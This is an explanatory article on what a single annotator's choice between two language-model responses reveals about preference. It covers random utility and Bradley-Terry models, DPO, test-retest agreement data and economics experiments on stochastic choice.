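# Preference attribution: what a single choice between two model responses says about a person's preference

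## What does it mean to treat a choice as a noisy signal?

Preference attribution is the step from "this person chose A" to "this person prefers A". Developers of AI systems routinely take this step when they improve a language model (a program that writes text in answer to a prompt). They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person picks as better, and train the model to produce more of what people pick. Each recorded pick is a pairwise choice, and a person who makes these choices for a dataset is an annotator. Standard practice treats the choice as a noisy signal, which means assuming that the annotator already has a preference and that the choice usually matches it but occasionally doesn't.

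*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma", which has been out of date since 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking the latest sources. If the annotator chooses the second, the training set gains the prompt, both responses, and a label showing which one was chosen.

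### Act, judgement and preference

The click shows that the annotator chose the second response. It probably reflects a judgement, made in a few seconds, that this response was better in some respect. Training also relies on a lasting preference, one that the annotator would express again next week and that carries over to other prompts. The click alone doesn't show which preference that is, because it fits a preference for true answers, for long answers, or for answers with a caveat attached. Someone who likes short answers might still click the long one here because the short one is wrong.

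Both steps can fail. A hurried annotator may click without judging the responses, while another may judge them but make a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeler who mistakes length for helpfulness and one who rewards a confident tone when the answer is false.

An annotator can also judge carefully and still report someone else's preference. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers give annotators, often without saying which. Annotators may extend the designers' own views to new cases, and then they should answer as the designers would. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority as representatives of the public, so that their choice counts because of who made it. The wording of the task influences which role they take. Annotators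 asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to apply the designers' view, and those asked what most people would find offensive have to guess what others think, so neither question is about the annotator's own preference.

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early model trained with human feedback. The report on it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the training target as the preferences of a particular group of labelers, influenced by their instructions, by the fact that it was a paid job, and by who was paying. The difference between choosing and preferring is also an old topic in economics. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert cites a 1973 work by the economist Amartya Sen for the point that the two differ.

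Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify two assumptions behind the usual reading: each person has a preference about the responses, and the task captures it. They accept both as a fair approximation when one response is plainly better, but doubt them for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where people may construct a preference while answering.

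### From clicks to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic form of RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they use the pairwise choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r of a response to a prompt. Then they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In current practice, RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers. Preference data mainly affect style and tone, which have no checkable answers.

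The second step uses the choices to train the reward model. For each record, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer. The loss is 0.13 for a click on Ramaphosa and 2.13 for a click on Zuma. The correction to the score gap is proportional to 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so one contrary click changes the gap about seven times as much as one agreeing click. The loss therefore has a rate of contrary clicks built into it, since the gap stays at 2 only if agreeing clicks are about seven times as common as contrary ones.

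Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal of the third step, high reward with a penalty for drift, and worked out which language model would meet it best for any given reward. Turned around, the result expresses the reward through that model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + (a term that depends on the prompt x alone)

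Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π_ref is the same for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out of Δ. Developers can then put the language model's probabilities directly into the loss above. This makes training much simpler but doesn't change how a click is interpreted, because Rafailov and colleagues still assume that some hidden reward generated the choices.

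In many datasets, only one person compares each pair of responses, so the noisy-signal reading has to rest on a single choice. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one labeler because of cost. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also collected a single label for most comparisons, but drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool as a check. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tried to measure disagreement in PRISM and found that no two people rate the same item, because each conversation has only one participant. The paper was able to use MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but it describes datasets that keep several people's separate labels as scarce.

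### Value plus disturbance

A single click can carry information about a preference only given some account of how preferences produce clicks. The usual account is a random utility model. Each response has a fixed value to the person, here the score r. At the moment of choice a random disturbance ε adds to or subtracts from that value, separately for each response, and the person picks whichever total is higher. So the person picks A over B when

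r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B, which is the same as ε_B − ε_A < Δ, with Δ = r_A − r_B.

When a person values response A more than response B, the probability that they choose A is the probability that noise doesn't reverse the difference in value. That probability depends on the size of the difference and on how the noise is distributed.

The idea comes from psychology. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the observation that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions gives different answers. He supposed that the excellence a person sees in a sample of handwriting, one of his examples, fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In his simplest case, where the fluctuations are independent and equally large, the distance between two samples is √2 times the z-score of the proportion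 of comparisons that one of them wins. A sample that wins 76 percent of the time is therefore above its rival by one standard deviation of a single sample's fluctuations.

Thurstone's law first applied to one observer who judges each pair many times, because one person's choices give a proportion only when they are repeated. He extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, which he noted was a further assumption, safe if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices. Using a modern dataset in which only one person judges each pair, and only once, requires assuming more than either version does. It works only because the reward model combines information from thousands of other pairs, most of them judged by other people.

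The standard formula gives each option a positive strength v and sets the probability of choosing A over B at v_A/(v_A + v_B). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, or how many. The axiom holds exactly when each option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the set, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A is chosen 75 percent of the time. Adding a third option of strength 1 changes the shares to 60, 20 and 20 percent, but A is still three times as likely to be chosen as B.

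The disturbance theory becomes the strength theory when the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. A standard Gumbel disturbance falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Let a = e^(r_A) and b = e^(r_B), and let u be response A's total.

1. B's total falls below u with probability exp(−b e^(−u)).
2. A's total lands at u with density a e^(−u) exp(−a e^(−u)).
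3. The product is a e^(−u) exp(−(a + b) e^(−u)). This equals a/(a + b) times another Gumbel density, one with a + b where step 2 has a.
4. Summed over every possible u, that density comes to 1, which leaves a/(a + b).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths e^(r_A) and e^(r_B). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r_A) gives 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), or σ(Δ), where Δ = r_A − r_B. This is the same function as in the training loss. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the reward model from random utility in this way in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

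Convenience probably explains the assumption that annotators' disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution better than any finding about how people read chatbot answers. The assumption leads to the logistic model, which usually fits data about as well as the normal one and is easier to compute. Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh (1967) with a theoretical argument for it. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the disturbances are normal, and if it is the strongest of them, the disturbances are typically Gumbel.

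### How many "wrong" choices the model allows

The formula gives how often people choose the lower-reward response for a given reward difference. The last column below is for two choices with independent noise, made either by the same person or by two people with identical scores.

| Reward difference Δ | Probability of choosing the higher-scored response | Contrary choices per 100 | Probability that two choices match |
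|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.91 |

A choice against the higher score is no evidence against the model. When the scores differ by 1, the model predicts such a choice more than a quarter of the time. Nor is the choice strictly "wrong", since Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that comparisons of this kind have no objective criterion of correctness, and that its proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones.

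Contrary choices are most common when the comparison is close. Few people should pick "Jacob Zuma" over an accurate answer. Lambert's lecture opens with a harder comparison between two competent short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, where a split near 50 to 50 would be unsurprising. A different assumption is a flat error rate, meaning that annotators hit the wrong button equally often on easy and hard pairs, and some training methods add a correction for it. Close cases are also common in practice because developers often draw both responses from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially between similar outputs, and that its authors agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time when picking the best of four.

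The noise also determines what a score means. Only differences between scores affect the choice probabilities, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. A difference of 2 means that people choose the higher-scoring response about 88 times in 100, not that it is twice as good. If people chose less consistently, the same strength of preference would produce a smaller difference, so the scores combine how strongly people prefer a response with how consistently they choose it.

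### What the word "noise" covers

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If every pair had a reward difference of about 1.65, people with identical values would produce that figure through random disturbances alone. People with firm and opposed values could produce it as well. The single term ε can stand for at least five things:

- Slips: the annotator misreads a response, loses attention or hits the wrong button.
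- Changing taste: the annotator meant the choice in March and would mean the opposite one in June.
- Context: the wording of the question, the order on the screen or the time limit tips the choice, with both responses unchanged.
- Absence of preference: the annotator has no view and picks because the form demands a pick.
- Differences between people: each annotator is steady, but they want different things, and the pooled record looks like one wavering person.

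*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" more narrowly, for unwanted variation such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, and counts disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal. The random utility formula does not separate the two. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that when an annotator picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, which is a Δ of 1.1 on the logistic scale, it is often right to infer a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. They object that the formula would also assign a number to someone who had no preference or who was following the order of presentation. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices reveal only which response people favour on balance, and not whether a split comes from lasting differences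 or from annotators who would have declined to choose if allowed.

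## How often do people reverse the same choice?

The most direct way to measure the noise in a choice is to ask the same person the same question again and count how often the two answers match. This is called test-retest agreement, and developers rarely collect the data for it. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) looked at benchmarks for machine-written text and found no data on whether the human judges agree with themselves.

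### A retest on chatbot responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a rare exception. Its main subject is whether people like a chatbot to use what it has stored about them. The 87 participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and a language model wrote two responses to each query, one with access to nine stored facts about the participant and one without. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The response without memory covered both options and ended by asking for the titles. The response with memory recommended one film per night, because the participant usually relaxes by watching TV. The participant rated this response "slightly better", on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

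Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. A repeat counted as a match if the person preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
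| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All repeats | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–78% |

The intervals are calculated as if the 75 repeats were independent, but the repeats come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The first two rows differ in the direction a random utility model predicts, since a weak preference should flip more often than a strong one. But with so few repeats, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in six.

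The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" answers and built their reward model on 291 of the 673 usable judgements that favoured one response.

Ordinary annotation may be less consistent than this, because participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had screened 100 candidate pairs per person for the 15 with the largest memory-related differences. However, the matching rule counts a change from a preference to "about the same" as a mismatch, so outright reversals make up at most 32 percent of the repeats.

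### Retests on other judgements

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of repeats, with inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language-annotation tasks. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items per task and labelled them again two weeks later, giving 3,200 repeated answers. They sorted texts into two or three categories rather than choosing between responses. In two of the tasks, they judged whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, which are usually considered matters of opinion. In the other two, which are supposed to have correct answers, they judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything.

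| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference of expressions | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Even the most consistent person matched their own earlier answers only 81.5 percent of the time, and the least consistent 67.5 percent, so the inconsistency doesn't come from a few careless workers. Supposedly objective tasks weren't reliably more consistent either, since people repeated their answers less often on entailment than on offensive language. The 25 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary items, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They also accept that inattention may explain part of the inconsistency.

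Their systematic review found that, of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out the time between the two answers, and most of the others repeated items within a single session, when people may remember what they said. Two of the studies varied the time between answers, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found less consistency after longer gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues use a related measure, an inconsistency ratio for each annotator, to ask whether a choice reflects a valid preference.

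More than half of the 56 papers are about machine translation, where one evaluation comes fairly close to pairwise choice. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014), in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, had researchers rank five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed, and split each ranking into ten comparisons. They reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

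κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement, and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as the sum of the squared shares of "better", "worse" and "tied" answers. Average kappa was 0.522 between a judge's earlier and later answers and 0.367 between different judges. With three possible answers, P(E) is at least one third, so these kappas correspond to raw agreement of at least 68 and 58 percent.

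Self-agreement also depended heavily on who was judging. In the previous year's English–Czech evaluation, kappa was 0.547 for researchers but 0.242 for paid crowdworkers.

The other recent retests are very small. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale, then repeated 24 pairs after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. Annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The reported average changes imply that every changed rating moved by one point. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three evaluators each saw three items twice and gave the same label in eight of the nine cases. Similarity ratings and image labels may well be easier to repeat than preferences.

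Language models also reverse their choices when they act as judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three models on comparisons of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent one gave the same verdict in all three of its runs only 61.3 percent of the time.

### What 68 percent agreement implies

Test-retest agreement compares two noisy answers, so it understates how reliable each one is. Suppose that a person picks their usual choice in a pair with probability p, that every pair is equally hard, and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. The answers match when both are the usual choice or both are the unusual one:

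agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)). For 68 percent agreement, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so p = 0.80. A person who makes their usual choice four times out of five will repeat an earlier answer only about two times out of three. In the Bradley-Terry model, a p of 0.80 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. The interval of 57 to 78 percent in the first table gives a p between roughly 0.68 and 0.87.

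The same p also limits how accurately a model can predict single recorded labels. The best strategy is to predict the person's usual choice every time, and each label matches that choice with probability p. At p = 0.80, even a reward model that always predicted the usual choice correctly would score 80 percent on average, because the other 20 percent of labels would differ from it unpredictably.

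The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may have more room to improve than the paper's main result suggests. It predicts 72.8 percent of the "much better" choices, which the paper describes as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9 percent. But that figure is how often one noisy answer matches another, and a predictor's answers needn't be noisy. Under the assumptions above, 73.9 percent agreement gives p = 0.85, so a predictor could get up to 85 percent of the choices right, 12 points more than the reward model does.

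Pairs vary in difficulty, however, and that lowers the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. If 36 percent of pairs are so clear that a person always answers them the same way, and the other 64 percent are coin tosses, agreement is 36 percent plus half of 64 percent, which is 68 percent again. The best possible predictor now also scores 68 percent, because it gets all of the clear pairs right and half of the coin tosses.

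All other mixtures fall between these two cases. To see why, write m = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain answer. Then

- agreement = ½(1 + the average of m²)
- ceiling = ½(1 + the average of m)

Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of m² and at most the square root of that average. Agreement of 68 percent therefore puts the ceiling between 68 and 80 percent, and agreement of 73.9 percent between 74 and 85 percent. The paper's comparison is right only if the choice in every pair is either certain or a coin toss. But noise can't explain the low accuracy of GPT-5.2, the off-the-shelf alternative. When asked directly which response the user would prefer, it was right 58.1 percent of the time, well below even the lower limit.

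Memory of the first answer changes the calculation too. If people recall and repeat their earlier answer for a share s of the pairs, and answer the rest afresh, then

agreement = s + (1 − s)(p² + (1 − p)²)

With s = 0.2, the observed 68 percent implies p = 0.72 instead of 0.80. With s = 0.36, it implies p = 0.5, which would mean that all the fresh answers were random. Participants could remember some of their answers after three days, especially as each returning participant repeated only seven or eight pairs on average.

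Two other possibilities would raise the estimate. The formula allows only two outcomes, so it doesn't account for moves to "about the same". If 8 of the 24 mismatches were such moves, people who picked a side both times picked the same one in 51 of 67 cases, which gives p = 0.86. Some participants may also have really changed their minds. If a person firmly held one view on Monday and the opposite view on Thursday, Monday's labels would be much more predictable than the retest suggests.

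### Agreement between different people

Researchers report inter-annotator agreement far more often than one person's consistency, since they can calculate it whenever two people label the same item. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects several early figures from OpenAI. In the 2019 work on language models, people picked the best of four responses, so chance agreement was 25 percent. Researchers agreed with paid labelers only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task. In the 2020 work on summaries, researchers kept in close contact with the labelers, and agreement reached 77 percent. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, but only after a screening that favoured people whose labels matched the researchers' own.

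How a study handles ties can greatly change how much disagreement it finds. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs of responses. Both groups could mark a pair as equal. They gave the same label to 70 percent of the pairs and favoured opposite responses in only 4.5 percent. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other marked the pair as equal.

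The pattern is more extreme in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which asked people to compare research ideas from different AI systems. Two human annotators gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time (interval 30 to 58 percent) but contradicted each other only 10 percent of the time. Without a tie option, people would have had to turn their ties into picks, and some of those picks would have contradicted the other annotator's.

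In some large datasets, annotators often disagree outright about which response is better, even when they can report a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted the pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24 percent of HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The 39 percent can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 27 percent disagreement between two people, because a group of four has more chances to disagree.

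These figures set a lower limit on how often people would repeat their own choices, but they can't replace a retest, because people who disagree with each other may each be perfectly consistent. If a group of people answer the same pairs and the noise in their answers is independent, they can't on average agree with each other more than with themselves, since differences in taste can only reduce the agreement between them. By that reasoning, InstructGPT's labelers would have repeated their own choices at least 73 percent of the time, somewhat more often than the ten people in the memory study. The limit can be close to the real rate. In the four tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues ran, two different people gave the same label to 67 percent of items, and one person asked twice gave the same label to 74 percent.

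## Why would a person choose differently when nothing has changed?

In the retests above, people changed their answer to the same question roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Economists call this stochastic choice and have studied it mainly with gambles. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) sorts the explanations into three classes. Suppose an annotator compares a short, correct answer with a longer one that explains more but rambles. She picks the short one on Monday and the long one on Thursday.

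- Error: she prefers the short answer on both days, but on Thursday she misjudged the pair.
- Changing preference: she was in a hurry on Monday and curious on Thursday, so each choice was right when she made it.
- Deliberate mixing: she is unsure which answer is better, and would rather pick each of them some of the time than commit to one.

The random utility model fits both error and changing preference, but it fits deliberate mixing less easily. In standard theory, a coin flip between two options is worth an average of the two, so it is never worth more than the better option.

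Agranov and Ortoleva illustrate deliberate mixing with a model in which a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each gamble by whichever gives it the lowest value. Suppose one gamble is worth $9 by the first valuation and $3 by the second, and another is worth $3 by the first and $9 by the second. The person then values each gamble at $3. A coin flip between the two gambles is worth between $3 and $9 by either valuation, so the person prefers the flip to either gamble alone.

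### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva reasoned that people who change their answer when a question is immediately repeated are probably doing so on purpose, since moods rarely change within seconds and someone who has just compared two options has little reason to compare them again. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes. In one part of the session, repeats of a question were far apart and unannounced. In a later part, each question appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one randomly drawn round paid out, which removed the usual reason for hedging across rounds.

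In "hard" questions, neither lottery was clearly better. For example, students chose between a lottery with equal chances of 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and one with equal chances of 32, 45, 45 or 56. In "easy" questions, one lottery was clearly better, and in "dominated" questions, one lottery paid at least as much on every roll of the die. Students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to let a computer flip a coin for them.

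| Questions | Varied when repeats were far apart | Varied when repeats came in a row | Paid for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Dominated | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 90% | 71% | 29% |

The table gives the share of students who did each thing at least once. These shares aren't comparable to the retest rates in the last section, which count answers, because a student who wavered on only one of seven questions is included in the 71 percent.

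Students whose preferences changed from moment to moment would have had no reason to pay for the coin, since at any moment they would have preferred one of the lotteries. The students' own accounts also suggest that they mixed their answers deliberately. Two coders agreed on how to classify the comments of 52 students who varied their answers in a row. Of these, 41 said they did it on purpose, mostly mentioning hedging or diversification, and six said they had changed their minds. The students also answered the second and third repeats of hard questions in about two seconds, barely long enough to move the mouse.

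People also vary their choices when no lottery is involved. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same question three times in a row, 34 percent of 47 students varied their choice between two schedules of payments. In another group, 42 percent of 57 varied their choice between splitting money equally among three people and splitting a larger sum very unequally.

The argument assumes, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, that the random disturbances to a person's utility don't change between answers given seconds apart. If they do change with every answer, a random utility model can explain the variation without supposing that the person wants to mix.

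*Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2014) presents evidence against that alternative. In one sitting, 69 students chose twice between the same two prizes: a €19 Starbucks voucher, or a €14 Starbucks voucher with a €10 Amazon voucher. The first choice had a 60 percent chance of counting, and the second had a 40 percent chance. A student with a favourite could have guaranteed getting it by choosing it both times, but 28 percent switched prizes between the two choices.

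Another 68 students chose only once, and 81 percent of them took the package. If independent disturbances explained the switching, students who chose twice should have picked the package just as often in their second choice. Only 64 percent did, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Some students apparently chose their favourite prize when the choice was more likely to count and the other prize when it was less likely to count. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people use chance to avoid feeling responsible for a choice they may regret.

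Students mixed much more often when the option was easier to see. In a further experiment, 28 percent again mixed by choosing differently in two rounds, but 53 percent chose a mixture when the form listed the same mixtures as options. Dwenger and colleagues also found contradictions when much more was at stake. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, any of which could decide their place, and 14 percent contradicted themselves for no strategic reason.

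### Do people waver because the options are close?

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025), accepted by *Management Science*, defends a simpler explanation. People contradict themselves most when the two options are worth nearly the same to them. Economists call this the strength-of-preference effect, and psychologists find the same pattern when people compare line lengths or the brightness of lights. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes this pattern.

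Agranov and Ortoleva argued that closeness in value couldn't explain their results, since the "hard" label predicted inconsistency far better than the difference in value did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the label is itself a measure of closeness. The lotteries in easy questions differed by 15 to 60 tokens in average payout and those in hard questions by at most 7.25, so a regression that includes both the label and the difference can't separate their effects. Agranov and Ortoleva had also picked the hard questions from a pilot in which people split about evenly and took a long time to answer, both signs of a near tie.

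Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses fixed in advance. The first, with 103 students, filled the gap with 30 new pairs of lotteries and repeated each pair four times at scattered points. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 separate questions, so that the measure of closeness in value didn't come from the choices it was used to explain. Inconsistency fell as the difference in value grew. The average student chose inconsistently on 50 percent of the hard pairs, 16 percent of the new ones and 1.5 percent of the easy ones.

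The same students then chose a mixture directly for each pair by picking one of five urns, which gave the first lottery a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance. Four repeated choices can produce exactly these proportions, so if people vary their choices in order to mix, their earlier choices should match the urn they pick. Students picked an urn that mixed the two lotteries in 945 cases, and their earlier choices matched it in only 15 percent of them.

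An exact match is a strict test, because a person who carried out her preferred mixture by tossing a mental coin each time would hit the right proportions in only about 40 percent of cases. But 15 percent is still far below that, and in 61 percent of the 945 cases the student had picked the same lottery all four times. Conversely, in about half of the cases where students had contradicted themselves, they later turned down a free mixture of the same two lotteries.

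The other two experiments let people flip a coin to choose between lotteries. Halving all the prizes, which brings the lotteries closer together in value, raised the use of a free coin from 4.7 to 5.5 percent of choices. This small change shows that closeness in value also affects how often people openly choose at random. In the last experiment, 221 people took the coin 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent when it cost between 10 and 50 pence.

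The 4.5 percent can't be compared directly with Agranov and Ortoleva's 29 percent, because it is a share of choices and theirs is a share of people. In the newer experiment, 56 of the 221 participants (25 percent) paid for a flip at least once. Both experiments therefore suggest that roughly a quarter of people will sometimes pay to avoid choosing, though rarely.

The two sides disagree partly because they describe different situations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix their choices when the chance is obvious, though they warn that telling people a choice will be repeated three times in a row may itself invite them to vary. They claim that a wish to mix isn't needed to explain ordinary inconsistency, where repeats come far apart. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) accept that preferences vary and people make mistakes, and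 present the wish to mix as an additional cause.

Annotation is more like the spread-out repeats, because annotators seldom expect to see a pair again. The better first guess is therefore that they waver because the two responses are close. Mixing may matter more when a choice involves a moral conflict. The 2022 overview describes an experiment in which about a third of people chose to let a coin flip decide between keeping €7.50 for themselves and giving €5 each to themselves and another person. When both options paid only themselves, 6 percent chose the coin flip.

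### When the comparison itself is hard

Closeness in value only partly explains why people choose inconsistently. In one of the dominated pairs in the first experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, students chose between a certain 103 points and a certain 98. The difference in value was about as small as in the hard pairs, yet only four of the 103 students ever chose inconsistently, far fewer than standard random utility models predict. People find this comparison easy because they have nothing to weigh up.

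Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they updated in October 2026, build a theory on this observation. A comparison is hard when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. In their model, the ease of comparing x and y increases with

|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y)

where v is an option's value and d measures how different the two options are. With the same difference in value, a pair is easier to compare when the options are more alike, and easiest when one of them is better in every respect.

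One of their examples compares three phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan Z costs $32 plus $1.60. For someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, Y costs about $61 and X and Z each cost about $50, so either saves about $11. Choosing X over Y takes almost no thought, because X's monthly fee is only five cents higher and its data is much cheaper. Choosing Z over Y means weighing a $21 higher monthly fee against a $32 saving on data. If d is the sum of the fee and data differences in dollars, ignoring their signs, the ratio of the total saving to d is 0.99 for X against Y and 0.21 for Z against Y.

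Shubatt and Yang tested such measures on large sets of repeated choices between products with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on pairs with the hardest tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. Neither closeness in value nor differences between people fully explained this. In the product choices, the experimenters set the value of each option, so participants could make mistakes, but changing tastes could not explain their contradictions.

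Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns that pooled data can make comparisons look difficult when people simply disagree. In an experiment where 31 people chose between snacks, 84 percent preferred KitKat to M&M's and 58 percent preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks. From those figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 88 percent would prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks, but only 61 percent did. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, but the same percentages would also appear if some people always chose fruit, others always chose chocolate, and most of them liked KitKat better than M&M's.

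Si checked all 680 sets of three snacks. The choices in 42 percent of the sets would be impossible if everyone shared a single scale of value, but none would be if people could have different tastes. In a much larger dataset on which of two distorted images looks more like an original, allowing for different tastes reduced the share from 30 percent to 0.1 percent. Differences in taste are therefore enough to explain the pooled data, though some comparisons may still have been harder than others. The results also don't contradict Shubatt and Yang's main finding, because differences between people can't by themselves make one person answer the same question in two ways.

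Both results matter for chatbot responses, especially long ones. Two short answers to a factual question may differ only in whether they are correct, but long answers may also differ in detail, tone and structure, with each better in some respects. Annotators then have to decide whether a clearer explanation outweighs a small factual error, and they may decide differently each time, even if one answer is much better for them overall.

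A reward model would underestimate the gap between two responses that are hard to compare, so a valuable improvement would look trivial. Suppose the probability of choosing the better response is σ(gap/c), where c is the difficulty of the comparison. With a gap of 2, annotators pick the better response 88 percent of the time if the difficulty is 1, but only 62 percent if it is 4. The standard formula leaves out c, so in the harder case it would estimate a gap of 0.5 instead of 2. Rescaling all the scores wouldn't correct this error, because c varies from pair to pair.

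Consistent choices can mislead too. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that how randomly people choose, how confident they are and how well they choose needn't go together. This is because randomness and confidence depend on how often people pick the better option, while the quality of their choices also depends on how serious each mistake is. An annotator who judges responses by how clearly they are formatted could be consistent, confident and usually right, but miss the occasional dangerous error in medical advice.

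### What each explanation implies for one choice

Applying these findings to annotation is an inference, because most of the experiments used lotteries and none asked people to judge text. People choosing between lotteries are told the exact prizes and odds, whereas annotators have to read a response to find its merits. Hedging also makes more sense with money at stake than in annotation, where pay rarely depends on which response a person picks. But people are at least as likely to be unsure when judging text, and the effect of closeness appears in so many kinds of judgement that text is unlikely to be an exception.

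What a recorded choice means depends on which explanation applies. For example, an annotator who would pick response A over response B in 75 percent of repeats may have just picked B.

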